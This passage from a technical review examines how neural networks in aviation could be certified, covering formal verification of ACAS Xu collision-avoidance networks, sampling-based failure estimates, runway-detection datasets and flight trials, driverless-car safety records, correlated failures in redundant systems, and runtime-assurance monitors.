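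For image classifiers, the property was usually local robustness. The tool takes one image and tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. It calculates the range that each unit's sum can take under those changes. If the range is 0.2 to 0.9, for example, the unit is always active and needs no split. Small changes leave many units in a fixed state, so a large network may need few splits.

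The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. If two units both output a number between 0 and 1, the calculated range of their difference might extend to −1 even if the two outputs are always equal. α,β-CROWN reduces this problem by tracking linear relations between units, and it splits a case into smaller ones when the ranges are still too wide to give an answer.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) considers formal verification intractable for networks of more than a few thousand units. That limit is too pessimistic for proofs about small changes to a single image, but more realistic for properties like those of ACAS Xu, which cover large parts of a network's input range.

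A local proof covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. In the tests with transformers, each colour value could move up or down by at most 1/255, or one step of brightness. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 such values. One proof covers 3 of the 256 possible levels for each value, so covering every possible image would take about 10^5,900 proofs. Nearly all of those images would look like static, but nobody has a rule for leaving them out. The two transformers also classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that an answer is stable does not make it correct.

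### Checking every entry in a table

If a system has only a few inputs, engineers can choose a finite set of values for each and run the network on every combination. Christensen and colleagues used this check to find the combinations that their networks got wrong, and stored the right advice for those in a correction table. They call a network and its correction table a Safety Net, and built one for a system that advises turns and another for a system that advises climbs and descents. In flight, a Safety Net rounds its measurements to the nearest checked combination and looks for it in the correction table. If the combination is not there, the Safety Net uses the network.

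| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each network | Distance, bearing and relative heading | Relative altitude, both aircraft's climb rates and time to closest approach |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct answers from the networks | 99.65 per cent | 97.77 per cent |
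| Entries in the correction table | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers trained and tested the network on the whole table, because the listed entries include no new cases. A poor network makes the correction table larger but does not make the combined system less accurate.

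Both systems answer much faster than ACAS X needs, since it updates its advice once a second. The horizontal system took about 20 microseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, and the vertical one took 46. At those speeds, a computer could check all 38.6 million entries in about half an hour.

The saving in memory is less convincing. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but their simplified systems have far fewer entries. A plain table with one byte for the advice in each entry would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Each table would be smaller than the corresponding Safety Net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

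The case for the network therefore depends on how well the method works at full scale. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. With similar spacing between entries, one part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries, over 20,000 times as many as one part of the simplified table. The researchers expect a full Safety Net to be considerably larger and describe theirs as a demonstration of the method.

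### What "zero error" means

The combined system has zero error only at the listed entries. Between them, its advice depends on rounding. The horizontal system lists bearings in steps of 9 degrees, so an aircraft 25,000 feet away could be almost 2,000 feet to one side of the position the system uses. The system rounds a time to closest approach of 49 seconds down to 40 seconds, but rounds 51 seconds up to 60.

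The original tables were designed for a different method, which blends the scores of neighbouring entries. A Safety Net can therefore disagree with the original system between entries even though the two agree at every entry. Christensen and colleagues say this departure is deliberate and leave a guarantee for continuous measurements to future work.

Mathieu Damour and colleagues published an earlier Safety Net in 2021 that did cover continuous measurements. They divided the input range into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. If the tools could not confirm this, the Safety Net used the correction table for the whole box. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only a time to closest approach of zero.

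Neither version would work for a network that takes camera images as input. Suppose engineers chose ten values for each input and checked one combination every 46 microseconds. Checking every combination would take half a second for four inputs, five days for ten and almost 150 million years for twenty. An image may have a million inputs. Engineers would also have no table of correct answers to compare with the network's output.

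### Properties that nobody can write as a formula

Proving a property requires an exact statement of it. An engineer can define "far away" for another aircraft as a distance, but there is no formula for which combinations of pixels show a runway. Researchers therefore prove other properties as substitutes for the one they want.

Local robustness is one substitute, but it relies on a person having labelled the original image correctly, and it covers only small changes in brightness. A slight camera movement can shift the white edge of a runway by one pixel and turn a dark pixel bright. Engineers could allow changes that large, but the permitted set would then include images of other things, for which the network should give a different answer, so a correct network would fail the check.

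Another substitute is a second network that generates the images. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a controller that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers connected the controller to an image generator that takes four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check whole ranges of position and heading instead of changes to one photograph.

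Such a proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. If it never produces images of standing water on the taxiway, the proof does not cover the controller's response to water. Engineers have to compare the generator's images with real ones, so they again face the problem of showing that a simulator is realistic.

### Rounding, sensors and motion

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer cannot store the extra 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers running the same network can therefore get slightly different outputs if they add its terms in a different order.

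Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for such differences, so the judges might have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to use permitted inputs exactly, and ran it on a fixed version of the software. They put counterexamples that missed the required output by no more than 0.0001 in a separate class, which could not overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer does the calculation.

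For an aircraft, engineers would have to prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error, or include the processor's arithmetic in the proof. An exhaustive check accounts for rounding automatically, but only on the computer that runs it, so engineers would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's processor or show that both processors give identical answers.

Even an exact proof about the network does not show that two aircraft will miss each other. The system may measure the other aircraft's position wrongly, the pilot may react late, or the other aircraft may turn. Researchers have proved some properties of the simplified systems together with the aircraft's motion by calculating every position the aircraft could reach under stated assumptions. But Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that none of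 them could both settle every case and scale to large problems.

If a proof covers only some situations, engineers also need to know how often aircraft meet the others. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ways to check whether simulated encounters follow the intended frequencies. The researchers found the chi-squared test, a standard method, unsuitable for large data sets. Suppose half of all encounters should come from the left, but 50.5 per cent of the simulated ones do. The test would accept 1,000 such encounters and firmly reject a million, although the difference is equally unimportant in both cases. The researchers instead measured the size of the difference. They checked each quantity separately, so a set of encounters could pass with the right distances and speeds but too few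 fast aircraft at close range.

### Proving a design and testing a theory

Harper had argued in 2000 that proof could answer only part of the question. He distinguished "design science", which covers how to describe a system and turn the description into a working product, from "natural science", which covers theories of how things behave in the world. Mathematical methods for software belong to design science. Engineers can use them to prove that a program matches its specification, and the proof remains valid until someone changes either. Because the proof takes the specification as its starting point, it cannot show that the specified behaviour is safe.

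Harper's example was a published specification of TCAS II, in which he counted about 20 pages on the specification language and only about five on how collision avoidance should behave. The same division applies to the successor to TCAS II. Christensen and colleagues showed that their system reproduces a table, which is a result about a design. The claim that the table's advice keeps aircraft apart is a theory about pilots, aircraft and sensors. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Harper held that tests can refute such a theory but never prove it.

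He did not think engineers should reject a theory for that reason. Airliners' flight-control programs use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's relativity has replaced it as the more complete theory. He wanted specialists to discuss how many serious attempts at refutation a theory of intelligent behaviour should survive before anyone relied on it.

The comparison with Newton is too favourable to learned systems. At an airliner's speed, relativity changes Newton's results by less than one part in a trillion, so engineers know how far they can trust the older theory. They have no comparable theory to predict how large a network's mistakes will be on unfamiliar images. Harper's distinction is still useful, because engineers can use it to identify the claim that needs testing after the proof.

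### Sampling in place of proof

Some researchers estimate the probability of failure near a given input instead of proving that it is zero. Levy and Perl propose certifying networks with a method called RoMA, which works in four steps:

1. It makes many small random changes to one input.
2. It runs the network on each changed input and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
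3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold.

RoMA does not need access to the network's parameters, and it can handle networks too large for exact methods. Levy and Perl report that on ACAS Xu networks of 300 units, RoMA's probabilities differed from those found by exact counting by less than 1 per cent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and had not finished after 24 hours on slightly larger networks.

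This agreement does not validate an estimate near 10^-9. In another example, Levy and Perl give the difference between 94.61 and 94.44 per cent as 0.17 per cent, so they appear to measure agreement in percentage points. By that measure, an estimate of 0.5 per cent would agree with a true probability of 10^-9 to within 1 per cent, despite being five million times too high. An estimate of zero would agree equally well with a true probability of 0.5 per cent.

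Closer agreement at common failure rates would not confirm a calculated probability of 10^-9 either. On a bell curve, that probability corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 samples usually lies only a little more than three above it, so the curve beyond that is extrapolated. Small errors also matter far more at that distance. If the true standard deviation is 5 per cent larger than the estimate, a calculated probability of 16 per cent should be 17 per cent, but a calculated 10^-9 should be about 5.5 × 10^-9.

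The curve may also have the wrong shape. Suppose one changed input in a million falls in a narrow region where the network fails, and the scores for all the others follow a bell curve. A sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including an input from that region. RoMA could then give an estimate of 10^-9 when the true probability is 10^-6. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such regions and lead regulators to certify an unsafe system. They also report that when the inputs are sentences with typing errors, the scores often fail the test for a bell curve, even after rescaling.

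An extension called gRoMA applies RoMA to a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and averages the results. It bounds the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which again requires more than 10^18 inputs for a margin of 10^-9. The method starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly, so the estimate excludes the network's ordinary mistakes. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an emergency braking system for cars, but they give no measured failure rate for such a system.

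Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, use sampling to check individual answers while the network is running. Their tool makes 1,000 small random changes to each input and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the count is too low, it refers the case to a person. They tested it on two networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Depending on the network and category, it caught between 86 and 99 per cent of the images they had altered to mislead the network. It accepted between 50 and 99 per cent of the unaltered images and would have referred the rest to a person.

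The researchers conclude that these results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards, but that the best categories are good enough. Their best result was for frogs, where the tool caught 99 per cent of 452 altered images. Even if it had caught them all, the zero-failure formula would support a detection rate of only about 99.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Before the test, the researchers also removed every unaltered photograph that the networks got wrong, so the results do not show how often the tool would catch an ordinary mistake.

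## How often do learned aviation systems fail in trials and service?

No failure rate exists for learned systems in certified, safety-critical service. In October 2025 AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. The available measurements come from stored images, simulators and a few test flights. Most give an error per image or a detection distance, which engineers cannot compare directly with a limit on failures per flight hour.

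### Finding the runway in an image

Much of the open research on runway detection uses an image dataset called LARD. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) combined synthetic images with hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) replaced the original approach positions, some of which they considered unrealistic, and added multi-runway airports, which handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. The new dataset has about 110,000 images from five virtual globes and flight simulators, and half of its airports appear only in the test set.

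Their first detector had an average precision of 0.967 on 53,610 views of runways. Average precision combines the share of runways the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if the network's box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. The same network scores 0.81 if the overlap has to be at least three quarters, and 0.70 when averaged over a range of stricter and looser thresholds.

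Missed runways and false detections both lower these scores, so none of them is a miss rate. The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a second detector, whose training data also included runways slightly outside the approved range of positions. It found 7,808 of the 8,178 such runways in the test set, so it missed about 4.5 per cent.

The overlap also does not indicate how dangerous an error is. The images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so at the maximum distance of 6,000 metres each pixel spans almost 7 metres. A runway 45 metres wide takes up about 7 pixels. A box of the right size would pass the test if it were two pixels too far to one side, but fail if it were three. Close to the runway, a three-pixel error would barely change the score.

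All the images in LARD 2.0 show good weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses the original LARD images, also assumes clear daylight, with a single runway fully in view. These results cannot support a claim about fog or darkness. Flight tests will be slow to fill the gap. *PASS* (2026), a paper on simulating precision approaches, points out that engineers cannot freely introduce bad visual conditions or reproduce rare failures in the air.

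### The Florida flights of 2021

The most detailed account of a learned landing system in flight is *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated a prototype to the FAA at several Florida airports, using a camera under the wing of a Cessna 182. One neural network found the runway and another extracted its outline, from which ordinary software calculated the aircraft's position. The paper describes two flights with eighteen approaches, each flight ending with a final landing. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures.

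On two approaches to a runway that was not in its training data, the system never settled on the right runway, because a parallel one came into view first. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. On two other approaches, the pilot turned sharply to test the system, and it lost track of the runway for a few seconds. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

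The second flight continued past sunset. The FAA's pilots reported that the system failed to detect the runway in evening conditions when they could see it themselves. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system engaged at shorter distances as the light faded, but still at more than one nautical mile during the approaches. It did not engage for the final landing, in conditions darker than it was designed for.

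The system therefore gave no guidance on 2 of 18 approaches, or 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 35 per cent. Counting the two brief losses would double the measured rate. Wrong guidance that looks right would be more dangerous than none. If it occurred on none of the 18 approaches, its true rate could still be up to 15 per cent by the zero-failure formula.

These figures describe one prototype, and some of its failures had causes that engineers could remove. It lost the runway in sharp turns because its computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues expected better hardware to make such losses highly unlikely. For the parallel runways, they planned to have the pilot confirm which one to use, which would not help on an aircraft without a pilot.

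### Taxiing and reading signs

Airbus has recorded far more flights than Daedalean demonstrated. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that the company's ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, recorded video on 400 flights over two years. Airbus is using the recordings to develop several functions, including one that identifies objects on the runway while the aircraft taxies. But the flights supplied images and did not test a finished system, so their number is weak evidence of such a system's reliability.

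The classifier in that study receives a small image already centred on an object, so its error rate could show how often it confuses one kind of object with another, but not how often the aircraft would fail to detect an object. Engineers would need to measure both to find the failure rate of the whole function.

The effect of a mistake also depends on how the aircraft uses the system's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) considers three uses for a network that reads airport signs. The network needs only level D as an aid on the pilot's electronic flight bag, level C as a safety monitor, and level B or A if its output helps to steer an autonomous aircraft. It could misread the same share of signs in all three uses, but only in the last would a misreading feed directly into control of the aircraft.

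### Detecting other aircraft

Ellis and Jennings (2024), in *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, compared one camera system and two radars made for drones. They mounted all three on a helicopter and flew 80 test points against another helicopter and a propeller aircraft, many of them on simulated collision courses. On average, the sensors first detected the other aircraft 20 to 40 seconds before the closest approach, which Ellis and Jennings considered short if a person has to decide what to do.

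The average detection distances were close to the manufacturers' specifications, but they varied greatly between encounters, and late detections matter most for safety. If warning times averaged 30 seconds and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about 7 per cent of warnings would come less than 15 seconds before the closest approach.

Daedalean also makes a camera system that detects traffic. Warwick reports in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System* that it detected other aircraft at up to 2.5 nautical miles in trials on two helicopters. At a closing speed of 200 knots, that distance would give 45 seconds' warning. In product information from April 2023, Daedalean claimed that the system tracked more than 95 per cent of intruding aircraft, with less than one false detection an hour.

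The hourly rate of misses again depends on how often other aircraft come dangerously close. If this happened once in 1,000 hours and the system missed 5 per cent of them, it would miss one every 20,000 hours, a rate of 5 × 10^-5 per hour. Not every miss would end in a collision, because a pilot might see the other aircraft or it might pass safely by chance. Ellis and Jennings therefore recommend a separate assessment for each combination of sensor, aircraft and airspace.

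### From errors in images to failed approaches

The published results use several different units.

| Function and source | Test | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detection, Bougacha and colleagues | 53,610 runway views in synthetic images, good weather | Average precision of 0.967 | Runway view |
| Runway detection, Durand and colleagues | Simulated positions, 33 rounds of sampling | Failure probability of 5.8 × 10^-3 | Sampled position |
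| Landing guidance, Balduzzi and colleagues | 18 approaches, from daylight to dusk | No guidance on 2 | Approach |
| Traffic detection, Ellis and Jennings | 80 flight-test points, one camera and two radars | 20 to 40 seconds' warning on average | Encounter |
| Traffic detection, Daedalean | Maker's claim, no sample size given | Over 95 per cent tracked; under 1 false detection | Aircraft; hour |

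Multiplying the error rate per image by the number of images per hour does not give the failure rate per flight hour, partly because successive images resemble each other. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in the runway's outline stayed correlated for about 3 seconds, or 18 images at the camera's rate of six per second. They calculated that a million images would take 46 hours of flight to record and six weeks for 20 people to label. If only one image in 18 counts as independent, those million images amount to about 56,000 independent ones. A test without errors would then support an error rate of about 5 × 10^-5 instead of 3 × 10^-6.

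Another reason is that the aircraft acts on estimates combined from many images. Daedalean's system passed its estimates through a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's recent movement. The filter smooths out an isolated error but helps much less when errors persist. Averaging 120 images over 20 seconds would reduce a random error by a factor of about 11 if every image were independent. If only one image every 3 seconds is independent, the error shrinks by a factor of less than three.

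A constant error does not shrink. On one approach in Florida, the system slightly underestimated its distance and height throughout because its database held the wrong width for the runway. The system estimates distance from how wide the runway appears in the camera image, so if the stored width is 10 per cent too small, the estimated distance will also be 10 per cent too small.

The result from Durand and colleagues shows how much these complications matter. Their software chose simulated positions for testing a runway detector and modelled where the detector failed. They stopped after 33 rounds to illustrate what an applicant does when a system misses its target. They estimated a probability of 5.8 × 10^-3 that the detector fails at a single position drawn at random from the last 4 nautical miles, with positions near the runway more likely to be chosen.

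At 90 knots, the aircraft flies those 4 miles in 160 seconds. If the detector has the same chance of failing at every point, the failure rate per approach depends on how long a miss lasts and how long a miss the aircraft can tolerate. If each miss lasts 3 seconds, like the errors Daedalean measured, the approach contains about 53 separate chances to fail.

| How long a miss lasts | What counts as a failed approach | Failures per approach |
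|---|---|---|
| The whole approach | Any miss | 5.8 × 10^-3 |
| 3 seconds, each independent of the last | Any miss | 0.27 |
| 3 seconds, each independent of the last | At least 9 seconds without the runway | 10^-5 |

The figure in the first row is 58 times Durand and colleagues' limit for a missed runway, 10^-4 per approach. With one approach per flight, it is 580 times the FAA's limit of 10^-5 for a major condition. The figure in the last row is well below Durand and colleagues' limit and about equal to the FAA's. All three rows start from the same measurement. The first row's assumption is the most cautious about long misses, and a cause such as poor light or an unusual runway could easily last for a whole approach.

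The failures could also be concentrated in one range of distances. Under the researchers' weighting, a detector that always failed beyond 3.7 miles and never failed closer in would have the same failure probability of 5.8 × 10^-3. It would miss the runway for about the first 12 seconds of every approach. Durand and colleagues suggest that their detector could meet its target if the aircraft used it only within 2 miles, so many of its failures probably did occur far out.

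Engineers would have to count complete approaches to replace these assumptions with evidence. The separate test set that Durand and colleagues describe contains 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If the images were independent, a test with no misses would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,200. If each flight contained one approach and a miss lasted for all of it, the same test would only support a rate below 28 per cent.

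### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much larger operating record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses learned perception with cameras, radar and laser sensors. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published an analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They estimated that Waymo's cars were in 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. The estimate has a wide margin of error because there were few such crashes. Waymo reported a total of 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025.

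This supports a claim that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers in the places where they operate. A similar claim about deaths needs more evidence. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. Showing a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 240 million miles without a death, by the zero-failure formula. The result would also depend on how analysts count deaths in crashes that other drivers cause.

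At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, 127 million miles is about 8.5 million hours. If the driving system had caused no deaths in that time, the record would support a rate of no more than 3.5 × 10^-7 per hour. That is below the limit for a major failure condition in an aircraft, but 350 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Supporting a rate of 10^-9 would take 45 billion miles without such a death.

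Crash rates also measure much more than perception. A Waymo car can miss an object with one sensor and find it with another, or brake late and still avoid a collision, and neither event would appear in the crash figures. It can also often stop when unsure. The record is therefore good evidence that a system containing learned components can be safer than the people it replaces, at least on roads, but it does not give a failure rate for those components that an aircraft designer could use.

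### Are errors still falling?

The National Academies report that the error rate on ImageNet, a large, general collection of labelled photographs, fell from 26 per cent with older methods to less than 3 per cent with deep learning. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

Scores on such a test can stop improving because some of its labels are wrong. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet's. Once a network's errors are about as common as the mistakes in the labels, a better network may not score higher, and a plateau would then show a limit of the test rather than of the network.

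For aircraft, the labels would have to be far better. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, a test of 30,000 approaches would have about 30 wrong labels, but the test for a limit of 10^-4 allows no failures. Engineers could examine every apparent failure and discard those that came from a wrong label. They would also have to check the apparent successes to find cases where the label and the network made the same mistake.

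Simulated images avoid some of this work because a program can label them. But Bougacha and colleagues found that the virtual globes and simulators placed the same runway in slightly different positions, and that an error of a few metres at one corner made a label unusable. They had to measure the runways separately for each source. They also discarded many images with badly distorted runways or missing markings. These steps make the labels more reliable, but researchers cannot use the final collection to test how well a detector works on a real runway whose markings have worn away.

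No published series tracks the failure rate of a learned aviation function on the same test from year to year. Scores on the two versions of LARD can't be used for this, because many images in the second version show several runways and its set of positions is different. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained on all five image sources had the best average score, and that leaving out any one source lowered it. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other sources.

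Unfamiliar conditions can change a learned system's performance much more than the gradual gains from training do. The National Academies describe a learned drone racer that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions easily outperformed it. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly found that their network's errors were consistently biased on one runway, most likely for lack of training data. They left that runway out when they calculated limits on the error, because it would have distorted the results. An operator could likewise bar the system from landing there, but only if someone had already discovered the problem.

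More data usually reduces errors slowly but predictably. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the error of several kinds of neural network fell as a power of the amount of training data. For one image classifier, ten times as much data roughly halved the error. The researchers expected such curves to flatten eventually, for example as they approach the Bayes error, the lowest error any model could achieve.

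If the detector tested by Durand and colleagues improved at that rate, reducing its failure probability from 5.8 × 10^-3 to 10^-4 would take about 700,000 times as much data. They had about 32,500 images for development, so they would need more than 20 billion. A different kind of network or better-chosen images might greatly reduce that number. They suggest using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which would require no new training images.

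## Can redundancy and monitoring make up for an unreliable model?

Engineers have long built reliable systems from less reliable parts by installing more of them than the job needs. Suppose an aircraft carries three channels, each with its own sensor, computer and software, and any one of them can do the job alone. If each fails with a probability of 10^-3 per hour and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is (10^-3)^3, or 10^-9. Showing that one channel meets the 10^-3 figure takes only about 3,000 failure-free hours.

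Now suppose that 1 per cent of one channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other two. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They raise the probability of losing all three channels by a factor of ten thousand, to about 10^-5. A fourth channel would not help if the same cause disabled it too.

Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures, provided the channels have separate housings and power supplies and no electrical connection. A design mistake, however, will make three copies of one program all fail on the same input. Some designers therefore ask separate teams to write different versions from the same specification, and take a majority vote of their outputs. The system can then fail when two of the three versions are wrong, so even if the versions fail independently, each with a probability of 10^-3, the system's probability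 of failure would be about 3 × 10^-6.

### Why separately written programs fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them. If every version had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. Joint failures were much more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Some researchers disputed the result, but Butler and Finelli note that later experiments confirmed it.

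One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 10^-3 of all inputs. Three versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10^-5, of all inputs, instead of the 10^-9 expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. A failure in one version makes it more likely that the input was hard, and therefore that the others failed too, even if the teams did not copy from one another or make the same mistake.

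Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two versions A and B that fail with probabilities p_A and p_B:

probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ is the difficulty of an input for a version, and the covariance measures how much the same inputs tend to be difficult for both. In the example the covariance is about 10^-4, 100 times the product, which is 10^-6. It could be negative if inputs that are hard for one channel are easy for the other. A camera and a radar might come closer to that than two programs that read the same camera, because fog that hides a runway from the camera may hardly affect the radar.

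Diversity can still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus's flight-control systems have flown a very large number of hours with apparently no critical failure where the designers used diverse software. An Airbus A330 had an accident in 2008 because of a poor method for removing false spikes from sensor data, but that software had no diverse backup. They see ample evidence that diversity improves reliability on average, but very little evidence of how much it improves the reliability of a particular system, which is the figure a safety assessment needs.

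### Why nobody can test for independence

Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could measure joint failures directly. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. Suppose they really fail together once in 10^7 hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate the failure probability of a three-version system as 3 × 10^-10 per hour, although the true figure would be about 10^-7.

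To rule out joint failures at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, engineers would have to test for as long as they would test a single system with that target. Experiments with less reliable programs can show that failures are not independent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot confirm independence for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail on one execution in a million and run once a second. The probability of a system failure in an hour is about 10^-8 if the versions fail independently, and could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 if they do not.

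### Do different neural networks make the same mistakes?

Networks have some additional reasons to fail together. If developers train several on the same images, the networks all lack examples of any kind of glare missing from those images, and they all learn from the same wrong labels.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared the errors that different models made on the same data, including image classifiers tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. All the correlations it reports between the models' errors are positive.

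When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between two networks' failures makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose each network fails on one image in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one image in a million. With a correlation coefficient of 0.01, both fail on about 11 images in a million. With a coefficient of 0.3, both fail on about 300 in a million, so the second network is right on only about 70 per cent of the images that the first gets wrong.

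Better networks may also be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among programs that answer questions in text, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did models from the same developer. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In a voting system, two models that gave the same wrong answer would outvote a third that was right.

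These figures measure agreement on wrong answers, not how often both models are wrong, and they do not apply directly to runway detectors. But a similar trend is plausible in vision, because as training removes the mistakes peculiar to each network, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will come from images that are ambiguous for any network, such as a runway in thick fog. Separate training data and different kinds of sensor therefore seem more promising than a second network using the same camera.

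### Voting over successive images

A designer can also repeat the measurement over time, by letting one network examine several images before the system acts. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses such a design to work out how good a network has to be. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera looks ahead, a network finds "No Entry" signs in its images, and the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. Pai derives the requirement in five steps:

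1. The pilots are still watching for signs themselves, so a failure of the warning is only a minor failure condition. Its limit is 10^-3 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which shows how failures of the parts combine, allots 4 × 10^-4 per flight to signs that the network fails to find. Pai halves this, on the assumption that an average four-hour flight meets two signs. The limit becomes 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation.
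3. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of 7 or more misses is the sum of C(12, i) p^i (1 − p)^(12 − i) for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This reaches 2 × 10^-4 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10^-5.
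5. The test must be precise enough to tell these two values of p apart. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the margin of error and allows a probability of 10^-3 that the error exceeds it. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent test images.

A network that misses one image in ten can thus satisfy a system limit of one missed sign in 5,000. Pai found no earlier work that systematically linked a system's safety objective to the performance of its model, as this method does. But the method assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles the sign. It also ignores false detections, which Pai accepts makes the requirements too lenient.

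The more serious assumption is that the 12 images are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, because they show the same sign moments apart, but argues that the assumption is used only to set the requirement. Engineers would still have to verify the finished system on realistic sequences.

The argument depends mostly on that verification. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, perhaps because the paint has faded. This adds only 0.001 to its miss rate per image, so that rate could easily stay below 0.1. But the system would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit. To detect such a problem, engineers would have to count signs instead of images. They would need about 15,000 separate encounters without a missed sign to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets the limit, according to the zero-failure formula.

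An encounter test of that size is feasible for a minor condition. For a catastrophic one, the same calculation would be tempting but dangerous to rely on. If the images were independent, a network that missed the sign in one image in 50 would give a system that missed one sign in a billion. Almost all of that improvement would come from assuming independence, and checking that assumption would take 3 billion encounters.

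### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Runtime assurance uses redundancy differently. The extra parts do not repeat the learned function's task, but stop it from doing harm:

1. The learned function produces a command, such as a steering angle.
2. A monitor compares the command or the aircraft's state with limits that engineers set in advance.
3. If a limit is crossed, a switch disconnects the learned function.
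4. A simpler fallback takes over and brings the aircraft to a safe state.

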